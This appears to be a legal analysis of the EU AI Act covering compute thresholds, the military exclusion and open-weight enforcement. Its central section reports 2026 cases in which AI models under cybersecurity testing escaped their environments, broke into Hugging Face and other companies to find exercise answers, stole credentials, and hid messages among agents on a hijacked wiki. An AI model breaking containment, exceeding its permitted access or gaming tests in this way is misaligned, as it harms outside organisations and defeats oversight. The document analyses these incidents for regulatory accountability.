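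A later snapshot can still trigger the first notice. If the original run used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the developer plans another 2 × 10^24 of fine-tuning, the total will be 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. The two-week notice period starts when the developer knows that it will do the extra training. If the developer begins a new large pre-training run instead, a new lifecycle starts, and it has to work out its duties again.

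The Commission's approach gives developers a reason to delay their first European release. A company that sells an early version in the EU brings all its later training on that model under the AI Office's supervision. A rival that releases nothing in the EU until its final version is ready can argue in the meantime that only the duty to notify applies.

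## Judging tests in which models broke into outside systems

The question of what the Act requires before a model's release was mostly theoretical until the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that models being tested had broken into other organisations' computers. The AI Office now has to decide whether it can act against either company.

### What the companies reported

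In July, OpenAI ran several models with reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, to measure their full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the exercises. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main intrusion to an internal research model, whose agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, copying private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) also reported that the models got into accounts on four outside services.

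Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, and the company announced its involvement on 21 July.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents within a day. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), all three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company, where a configuration error had left machines connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access.

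In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

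The earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic identified all three on 24 July, began notifying the organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not name the organisations or their countries.

*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a test.

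### Released and unreleased models

Many lawyers' first reaction was that the Act does not apply. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that it "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The argument is that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market, so Article 2(8) excludes them.

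That is a good argument for the two internal models, but Article 2(8) stops protecting work on a model once the model is on the market. At least one of OpenAI's models was probably on the market already. OpenAI said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face, which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol had already been released. Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026) likewise describes only the other model as unreleased.

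| Model | Part in the incidents | On the EU market at the time? | Does Article 2(8) exclude the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller part in the Hugging Face break-in | Probably | Probably not |
| OpenAI's internal research model | Main part in the Hugging Face break-in | Probably not, unless it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale | Probably |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs against one company | Depends on the date of each run | Only for runs before release |
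| Claude Mythos 5 | Break-in at a security company | Uncertain; Anthropic released it to approved partners in June | Only for a run before the first EU partner had access |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Break-in at one company | Probably not, with the same exception | Probably |

The companies are unlikely to help their case by arguing that the versions they tested, which ran with fewer safeguards, were not the ones on sale. The Commission's single-model rule would cover both versions, and some of the missing safeguards were never part of the model. Anthropic's models, for example, kept their safety training but ran without the separate monitoring software that the company adds for customers.

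Anthropic could therefore be in a weaker legal position than OpenAI, even though its incidents were smaller. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, while Anthropic's most serious incident involved Opus 4.7, a commercial model. The exclusion for testing does not apply if Anthropic ran those tests after it started selling Opus 4.7 in Europe, but it probably does if the tests took place in the weeks before the launch.

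The tests may be lawful even if the Act covers them. Article 55 requires providers to carry out adversarial testing of models with systemic risk, and hacking exercises are an obvious way to do so. The Commission would therefore have to object to how the companies ran the tests.

### Whether testing can count as internal use

For the two unreleased models, the Commission needs another argument. It told MLex in September that using a model internally, as in the testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident case by case. Lagodinsky, the member of the European Parliament who had called for clarification, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

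Testing alone is a poor example of internal use, because Article 2(8) expressly excludes testing done before a model is placed on the market. That exclusion would cover almost no testing if the first test counted as placement. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that staff also used the model for ordinary work, such as writing code for a product. Neither company said in its account of its incidents whether staff did so. The staff would probably also have to be in the Union, because the case for covering purely American use of an internal model is weak.

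The research exception in the definition of a general-purpose model is another obstacle. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, calls this clause "fatal" in the present cases and concludes that the Act has a structural gap for unreleased models. This is right for a model that has its own pre-training run and no users outside the laboratory.

OpenAI's prototype may already count as being on the market. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and its account concerns reinforcement learning in May and June, a later stage of training that normally starts from a pre-trained model. If OpenAI started from the same pre-trained model as for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on the market, the Commission would regard the two as one model, even though OpenAI never intended to release the prototype. The AI Office should ask about the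 pre-trained model first, because the answer could make the dispute about internal use unnecessary.

### Whether an escape is a real-world test

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A model that breaks into a real company's systems is plainly operating in the real world, but it is less clear that the break-in counts as testing. The Act defines such testing as planned tests that gather data on a system, and OpenAI did not set out to gather data from Hugging Face's servers.

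The Commission could answer that Article 2(8) protects developers because a test in a closed environment puts no outsider at risk, so a developer should lose that protection if the environment is not closed. This argument fits Anthropic's incidents better than OpenAI's. Irregular's machines had internet access throughout, although Anthropic believed they were a sealed simulation. OpenAI had isolated its models, which had to defeat its controls to get out. Even so, the wording of the definition favours both companies, and a court would be reluctant to stretch it in a case about fines.

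A Commission official told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny.

A model that loses an exclusion still falls within the Act only if someone has supplied it on the EU market. Hugging Face was attacked, but it did not receive a model. Anthropic says that none of its models copied themselves out of the company. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaped agent has gone into service, and that seems right on the wording of the Act.

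Article 2(1)(c), which covers systems whose output people use in the Union, is also a weak basis for applying the Act to these tests. The victim of a break-in is not using the attacker's output in any ordinary sense, and recital 22 refers to output that the company intended for use in the Union. Even if the provision applied, it covers only systems, so it would not make the duties for models apply.

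Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that the Act "cannot be read as creating a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. His argument relies on the Act's purpose, which the Court of Justice takes seriously. It is a good reason to read the exclusion narrowly where a company already has duties for a model, but a weaker reason to create duties for a model that nobody has supplied, especially since computer-crime and cybersecurity law may apply to the same break-in.

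### The argument from failed risk assessment

According to people who spoke to Bloomberg, cited by Stanciuc, the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this theory, the Commission only has to show that a provider with existing duties failed to assess or reduce a risk, and does not have to describe the escape as a supply.

The Commission already expects providers to consider these risks. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyber offence. The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties run from the start of the large pre-training run until the model's retirement. That statement seems to conflict with the official's promise not to enforce in the testing phase. The Commission may mean that the duties exist throughout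 but that it will act only when a test affects outsiders. That would be a choice about enforcement priorities, since Article 2 contains no such condition.

OpenAI's own account gives the Commission useful evidence. An internal team saw agents exchanging messages without permission and reaching the internet in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests soon afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed and failed to act on several warning signs.

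OpenAI also found that 198 of the 898 exercises had not been solved by any of its models before the incident. These accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed among themselves. Careful assessors might have asked what very persistent agents would do when they could not finish a task, though that question is more obvious in hindsight.

Anthropic did not notice the earliest incidents for about three months. The company acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, but a provider cannot easily transfer its duties to a contractor. These facts matter because the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent conduct.

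The theory still applies only if there is a model that the Act covers. OpenAI had to assess the risks of GPT-5.6 Sol, including those from testing it with reduced safeguards. It is harder to argue that this assessment should have covered an unrelated prototype. However, the two ran in the same test environment, and a failure there endangered outsiders whichever model was running.

A separate claim might concern security under Article 55, which requires adequate protection for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. The claim would be strong if the cluster gave access to the weights of a released model. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

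All these claims face a timing problem because the incidents happened before the Commission could investigate or impose fines. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but, as Tech Policy Press noted, the Commission did not gain those powers until August 2026. The companies will probably argue that the Commission cannot fine them for conduct that ended before then. The Commission could reply that the duties were already binding and that the law delayed only their enforcement. It would have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August 2026, such as incomplete reporting or test environments that were still insecure.

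The single-model rule could also help the companies. If a version from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 4.7 reached the EU market before 2 August 2025, the provider has until August 2027 to comply for that model. To use this defence, a company would have to disclose which of its models share a run.

### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

Under Article 55, a provider whose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay". Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

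- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Neither company reported any injuries, and Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is arguable, given the number of servers involved. The third item may be the most relevant, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. If the several hundred rows that Opus 4.7 reached included personal data about Europeans, the incident could qualify.

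The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, is broader. Its Measure 9.3 includes serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category and sets a deadline for an initial report in each case, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| Result | Deadline for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
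| Serious cybersecurity breach related to the model, including cyberattacks and theft of weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The break-ins best fit the category of incidents that must be reported within five days. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so its report was due by 25 July. Anthropic identified its incidents on 24 July, so its report was due by 29 July, the day before it disclosed them publicly.

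Foo reported on 31 July, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. OpenAI therefore met the deadline if an informal briefing counts as a report. Anthropic may have met it too, depending on whether it contacted the Commission by 29 July or only on the morning of its announcement. After the initial report, the Code requires updates at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution.

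Two other OpenAI cases are less clear. In May, its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software registry. Soares says that the Act required OpenAI to report the incident and that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI did not file a report. The Act would require one only if it covered one of the models and the incident was serious enough.

In the other case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts to pass messages to one another. Fortune (2026) noted that the Act might require disclosure, although no US legislation did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI later filed a report, but the Commission would not say when.

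The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* observed that the case fits neither the Code's category for security breaches nor its category for serious harm. It is alarming for an AI agent to fill an abandoned website with messages, but this may do little harm. The Act's definition depends on the damage an incident causes, so it can exclude early signs that a model is escaping control. OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution, and filing it is not an admission that the Act applied.

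### The proceedings so far

The AI Office began with a general inquiry. In late August, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent its first formal requests for information, which went to more than 30 companies. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Constantin reported that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

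OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, which became public in October. It asked for more detail on the break-ins and asked whether they had affected organisations based in the EU.

On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January 2027, according to Bloomberg's sources. The Commission had not found that either company broke the law, and opening a case would not settle whether the Act applies.

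If the Commission finds a breach, a fine may be more useful than an order. The Act allows the Commission to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, contrary to Scannell's statement to MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market. But such an order would achieve little against OpenAI's prototype, which the company had already deactivated and encrypted by 28 July. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made a similar point to Soares, noting that a provider can say it has shut one model down and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators might instead restrict models' internet access until the provider has fixed the safety problems. For an unreleased model, the Commission would first have to establish that the Act applies.

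### Facts that would decide the cases

An official or lawyer assessing either company should try to establish the following facts, roughly in this order:

1. Which pre-training run each model came from, and when any version from that run first reached an EU customer. This determines whether the Act covered the model and whether the transitional period applies.
2. The date of each test run. For Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, a difference of a few days could decide whether Article 2(8) applies.
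3. Whether staff in the Union used either internal model for anything besides testing.
4. What each company's risk assessment said about test environments, and who knew of the early warnings.
5. When each company learned of its models' involvement, and what it told the AI Office on which day.
6. Whether the break-ins affected organisations or people in the EU.

The sixth question has received the most attention, and we know part of the answer. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Euronews' reporting. OpenAI's timeline also mentions credentials stolen from Hugging Face servers in four unnamed regions. The locations of Anthropic's three victims are not public.

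European victims would matter less to whether the Act applies than the Commission's statements suggest. Anthropic's duties for Opus 4.7 already applied if the model was on sale in Paris when it attacked a company in Texas. If OpenAI's prototype was outside the Act, attacking a server in Frankfurt would not have brought it within the Act. But European victims would help the Commission show that a risk had a significant impact on the Union market, which is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk. They would also make a breach of EU data-protection law more likely, and therefore a serious incident that the provider had to report.

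## Applying the military and national-security exclusion

Article 2(3) would have been a further obstacle for the Commission if an army had run the same hacking exercises to prepare for war. It excludes AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. It does not mention general-purpose models, so a developer that sells one model to both banks and armies still has its duties for that model, even though the Act does not cover the army's use of it. The exclusion is harder to apply to models that a developer adapts or trains for a defence ministry.

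### The three parts of Article 2(3)

Under the first part, the Act does not apply to areas outside the scope of EU law and does not affect the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity a state entrusts with the work. A private contractor that runs an interception tool for an intelligence service can therefore rely on this part too. It largely restates Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Unlike the other two parts, it mentions only national security, not military or defence purposes.

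The second part excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone markets them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, with or without modification. Any one of these activities can qualify on its own. An army that uses translation software only to read intercepted messages therefore has none of a deployer's duties, although the company that sells the software to everyone remains bound as its provider.

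This part of the exclusion is not limited to any particular country's armed forces, so it would also cover American forces using a system at a base in Germany. The source of funding does not matter either. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reported in October that France had failed to win European funding for Arcadia, a military command-and-control project involving Mistral AI, the Paris-based model developer. EU money would not have brought Arcadia under the Act, because legislators based the exclusion partly on the EU's common defence policy.

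The third part excludes systems that are not placed on the EU market and whose output is used in the Union exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Suppose a contractor in Virginia analyses satellite images with AI and sends the reports to the Dutch defence ministry. Without this exclusion, Article 2(1)(c) would cover the system. If the ministry also passed the reports to the police for a smuggling case, the use would no longer be exclusively military.

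### Dual-use systems and changes of purpose

The EU AI Act's Recital 24 explains what happens when a system serves both excluded and ordinary purposes, or moves from one to the other.

| Situation | Result under recital 24 |
| --- | --- |
| A company sells a system for both military and civilian or police purposes | The provider must comply, but the army's use stays outside the Act |
| An army uses a system sold only for civilian or police purposes | The army's use is outside the Act |
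| Someone turns a military system to civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily | The Act applies, and whoever uses the system for that work should make sure it complies |

The word "exclusively" therefore matters most to sellers. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that companies supplying AI for both excluded and regulated uses will have to develop at least two types of system, one compliant and one not. That seems too strong, since an army may use the compliant one. A supplier needs a second version only if the army wants something that the Act's requirements rule out.

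The last row is the hardest to follow in practice. An army that lends its drone-image software to rescue teams after a flood takes on few duties, because finding stranded people is not normally a high-risk use. If the police borrow the same software to identify faces in a crowd, the system must meet the high-risk requirements once those apply. The Act already prohibits most live face recognition by police in public places. The original developer may not have designed the software with any of these rules in mind.

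Mistral's work for the French armed forces shows how easily military and other purposes mix. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the deal is open to the armed forces and to public bodies attached to the ministry, including the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* says the agreement runs for three years from December 2025 and lists summarising reports, translating manuals and searching maintenance records among the expected early uses.

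An officer who summarises intelligence notes with a Mistral assistant is using it for an excluded purpose. But the Atomic Energy Commission also does civilian research, and the exclusion does not cover a physicist there who uses the assistant to study solar cells. If Mistral supplies the same assistant to both, it should comply with the Act as the provider. This would take little work, because an office assistant is not high-risk and the main duties concern disclosure.

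In early 2025 the ministry also opened a generative AI platform to all its staff, civilian and military, according to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Le ministère des Armées se dote d'une plateforme d'IA générative multiservices* (2025). The exclusion is better applied by task, partly because the Court of Justice interprets security exceptions strictly, as Vogiatzoglou notes. Drafting orders for troops would then be excluded, but software that ranked applicants for a kitchen job at a barracks would not be, even though the ministry could argue that everything it does serves defence.

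The same test applies to intelligence agencies. In June 2026 France announced that its domestic intelligence service would replace the American company Palantir with a French one, ChapsVision, according to Großwald's *France's DGSI Drops Palantir for ChapsVision After a US AI-Access Restriction*. Software that ChapsVision supplied only for tracking foreign spies would be outside the Act, even though a private company made it. If ChapsVision sold the same product to police forces for burglary cases, it would have to comply with the Act.

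### The dispute over "exclusively"

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The member states' negotiating position of December 2022 added defence and national security and dropped "exclusively". The final text kept these additions but restored "exclusively". The opening sentence of recital 24 still omits the word, which a ministry might try to exploit, but the recital's rule on mixed purposes makes sense only if the exclusion covers exclusive purposes alone. The article, which does contain the word, also prevails over the recital.

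Recital 24 gives the official reasons for the exclusion. It calls public international law the more appropriate framework for military uses, especially those involving lethal force. For national security, it cites the member states' sole responsibility under the treaty, the operational needs of the work and the national rules that already govern it.

France has since given defence AI a special status. In the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), the minister, Catherine Vautrin, declared it an essential security interest, on a level with nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The declaration allows exceptional purchasing procedures, which she said could cut delays from months to weeks, but it does not exempt anything from the AI Act. It defines defence AI as AI built into systems that permit the use or suppression of force. This definition is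 much narrower than the purposes in Article 2(3) and would hardly include a tool for translating manuals.

Civil-society groups objected to the exclusion from early on. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, or ECNL (2022), complained that an early draft from the governments didn't make clear whether the exclusion covered systems that companies develop on their own initiative to sell to armies. The final text does cover them, because it applies no matter who places the system on the market. ECNL also found it unclear whether military activities included work without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The addition of "defence" probably brings that work under the exclusion too, which favours the governments.

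The larger worry is that governments will classify policing or border control as national security. Statewatch's *Cop out* lists possible uses of AI such as analysing air traffic for "irregular travelling patterns" and assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, although Statewatch knew of no current use for these purposes. Such uses should not qualify for the exclusion, since recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security within the Act. But the ministry makes the first decision about what counts as national security, and if it keeps the system secret, regulators may never be able to question that decision.

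### The Court's 2020 rulings on private companies

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in two cases about laws that made telecoms companies store their users' traffic and location data or pass it to the authorities. *Privacy International* came from the United Kingdom, and *La Quadrature du Net and Others* came from France and Belgium. In the second case, nine governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because the national laws protected national security.

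The Court disagreed, holding that the "mere fact" that a state acts to protect national security does not make EU law inapplicable. The EU's directive on electronic privacy applied because the national laws regulated what private companies did. Measures that a state carries out itself, without imposing duties on those companies, fall under national law.

Vogiatzoglou argued in the Verfassungsblog article that Article 2(3) ignores this distinction and arguably conflicts with the case law, which would take precedence over the Act. The judgment gives good reason to doubt that they conflict. The directive in that case excluded "activities of the State". The CJEU contrasted it with an older data-protection directive, which had excluded all data processing for defence and state security, whoever carried it out. Article 2(3), which applies "regardless of the type of entity", resembles the older,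 broader wording. Legislators may also choose not to regulate something. A company that sells a purely military system can therefore probably rely on the exclusion.

Two other parts of the ruling do carry over. The first is its definition of national security, which the Court tied to threats that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental structures, such as terrorism. It treated ordinary crime, even when serious, as a lesser matter. Vogiatzoglou objects that the boundary depends on how grave and immediate a threat is, which a developer cannot know when it puts a system on the market. That is true, but a developer in doubt can comply, and its intelligence customers lose nothing.

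The second is the principle that a government's security interest does not by itself free a company from duties under EU law. This matters for general-purpose models because the exclusion does not clearly cover them.

### Models that an army uses

The second and third parts of Article 2(3) refer only to "AI systems", whereas Article 2's research exclusions also mention "AI models". In July 2026 legislators amended paragraphs 2 and 7 of Article 2 and added a paragraph 13, but did not change paragraph 3, as the amended text of the EU AI Act shows. A court would be reluctant to read "AI models" into those parts of paragraph 3, because legislators could have included the term when they drafted the Act or when they amended it.

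The easiest case is a commercial model that an army also uses. French civilian ministries have also been testing Mistral's proprietary models, under an agreement described in the French Ministry of the Economy's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025). A model supplied to such customers is on the EU market, and Mistral's duties for it continue whatever the army does with it. However, Mistral's products will run on France's own infrastructure, according to a LinkedIn statement that Marchandon quoted. If a model malfunctioned in a military exercise, the company might therefore never learn of the incident and be unable to report it.

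The exclusion is harder to apply to a version adapted for a defence ministry. Mistral has also said it will fine-tune models on defence data. Under the Commission's single-model rule, a version that Mistral fine-tunes from a model already on sale counts as the same model. Read literally, the Act would then require Mistral to document the defence data for the AI Office and include it in the public summary of training content.

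Legislators are unlikely to have wanted that result, and the first part of Article 2(3) offers a way to avoid it. It limits the whole Act, including the rules for models, and protects a state's national-security powers even when a company does the work. On that basis, Mistral could reasonably withhold classified data and the results of military tests, but it could not stop documenting the commercial model or, if the model has systemic risk, stop assessing it. The 2020 rulings support this distinction, because France's security interest does not extend to everything Mistral does.

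If the ministry did the fine-tuning itself, it would become the provider of a new model only by modifying the model enough to count as a downstream modifier and then placing the result on the market, rather than merely using it.

The last case is a model trained from scratch for one ministry. *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (Mistral AI, 2026) describes joint research between Mistral and AMIAD, the French defense ministry's AI agency, on multimodal models, robotics and embedded systems. Such a model is therefore easy to imagine. If AMIAD trained it with its own staff on a military supercomputer, nobody would have supplied a model to anyone. The Commission's main argument for covering internal models would also fail, because it depends on a system going into service under the Act, and the Act would exclude this one.

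If a company trained the model under contract, a literal reading of the Act would oddly require it to publish a summary of a military model's training data, because one paying customer is enough for market placement. If the model had systemic risk, the company would also have to notify the Commission. To avoid these duties, the company can rely on the first part of Article 2(3), or it can deliver the model only inside a finished military system and argue that the model shares the system's exclusion. The first argument is better when the customer is a member state, because it rests on the treaty as well as the Act. The second is untested and fits poorly with the Commission's view that a company releasing a product also places the model inside it on the market.

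A foreign army cannot use the first answer, because that part of the exclusion protects only the member states' powers. This could affect American developers, since the US government has given defence contracts to Google's AI business and others, as Space War reported in May 2026. A model that a US laboratory supplies to the Pentagon for use in America is not on the EU market. But if American personnel in Germany started using a model trained only for them, the exclusion would cover their system but might not cover the model. The Commission would be very unlikely to pursue such a case, but the text does not clearly rule it out.

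### Oversight of excluded systems

When the exclusion applies, neither the AI Office nor a national market surveillance authority can use the Act to inspect the system. Several other controls remain, but most address how a state uses AI rather than whether the AI is safe.

EU data-protection law still applies in many cases. According to Vogiatzoglou, the law exempts national-security work only when purely governmental bodies carry it out, so it would cover data that an internet company or a police force first collected. The reach of EU law is less certain when a state buys surveillance software from a private company, and *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* describes the law in this area as "unclear and convoluted".

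National constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights apply even to work a state does entirely by itself. The Convention has no general exclusion for national security, so someone whom an intelligence service has wrongly targeted with AI can in principle go to court, but only after finding out about it. The Council of Europe's newer AI treaty adds little, because it has its own national-security exception. International humanitarian law governs how armed forces use AI in war, and EU export controls may limit which dual-use products a company can sell abroad.

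Developers can also set conditions in their contracts. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over such conditions went to court, although Space War reported that tensions had since eased somewhat. Staff at Google DeepMind have protested against sales to American and Israeli forces. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, accepted that the company is responsible for choosing whom it works with, but guaranteed customers "total sovereignty over weapons operation". On those terms, a supplier has little control over a model after handing it over to run on military computers.

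In France, that leaves much of the day-to-day supervision to AMIAD, which oversees the Mistral agreement. The ministry has also told AMIAD to speed up purchases of defence AI, so AMIAD lacks the independence of an outside regulator.

Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities will decide how strictly to read "exclusively", and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ between countries. An authority that doubts a claim to the exclusion can start by asking the supplier who else has bought the system, without seeking classified files. If even one buyer is a police force or civilian agency, the supplier would have to comply with the Act.

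## Enforcing the Act against model weights already published

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over the model to everyone who downloads them, as a supplier does to a defence ministry that runs a model on its own computers. In the European Commission's view, uploading the weights places the model on the EU market and makes the developer its provider, so the Act applies unless the release is non-commercial.

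The Act is hard to enforce against published weights because nobody can recall the copies. Legislators acknowledged in recital 112 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) that after an open-source release the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement".

### What an open licence exempts

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) covers only AI systems, such as a coding assistant that volunteers share online, so it does not cover someone who publishes a model. That person must rely on Article 53(2), which lifts the duties to document the model, and Article 54(6), which lifts the duty to appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content because, according to Recital 104, publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what data went into them.

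The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list terms that disqualify a licence, including bans on commercial use or redistribution and a requirement to get a separate licence above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate licence, so the model does not qualify, even though people routinely call it open.

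A provider may check users' identities, and may forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and objective. It may also sell optional support. It loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there.

The last sentence of Article 53(2), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models with systemic risk from the open-source exemption.

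Below that level, a laboratory in Singapore that publishes a model that qualifies for the exemption needs no representative in the Union, so the AI Office has nobody in Europe to contact about the laboratory's remaining duties.

### Which open-weight models have systemic risk

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, outsiders can estimate the training compute with the same formula that developers use (six times the product of the two). Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which it released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

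6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the Act's threshold of 10^25 for presuming systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released five months later, has more parameters in total (671 billion) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Pre-training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold.

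By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and they trailed the best closed models by some months. Huxiu reported in August that European companies were moving some of their work to models such as DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM-5.2. The Act does not impose the full systemic-risk duties on models just for having 70 billion or more parameters, although Huxiu stated that leading Chinese models of that size owe them. A conventional 70-billion-parameter model would need about 24 trillion training tokens to reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, can be far larger and stay below the threshold.

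A company deciding whether one of these newer models passes the threshold should treat an estimate from parameters and tokens as a minimum. If that estimate comes to 8 × 10^24, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data may well take the model over the threshold.

A provider can also contest the presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. The European Commission expects the level of the most advanced models to rise over time, so the provider of an open-weight model that trails them by eight months could argue that it no longer belongs among them. If the provider succeeded, it would be exempt from the risk duties and, with a suitable licence, from most of the paperwork. This is a weakness in the test, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's network can still do so after a better model appears.

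If the Commission designates an open-weight model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, the systemic-risk duties may also begin months after the weights became public.

### What the Commission can ask for under Article 93

The Commission's powers over a non-compliant or dangerous model are in the European Commission's *Article 93*, a text that includes the July 2026 amendments. Where "necessary and appropriate", it may request that a provider:

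- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training summary and the representative
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation by the AI Office has raised a serious and substantiated concern
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

The third item contradicts Barry Scannell, who told MLex in September that the AI Office cannot restrict models on the European market. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) also lists restriction, withdrawal and recall among the ways to enforce the duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) interprets the article the same way. Four days after Scannell's comments appeared, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*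 (Cornelißen, 2026).

Scannell's better point is that Article 93 lets the Commission make requests to providers but does not let officials delete a file. If a provider refuses, the sanction is a fine. Scannell added that a restriction might not matter if the model stayed available on the internet, which is largely right for published weights.

| Measure | A model that runs only on the provider's servers | Weights that anyone can download |
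| --- | --- | --- |
| Comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The provider can do it at any time. | The same |
| Reduce a systemic risk | The provider can add filters or retrain the model for all users at once. | The provider can publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. |
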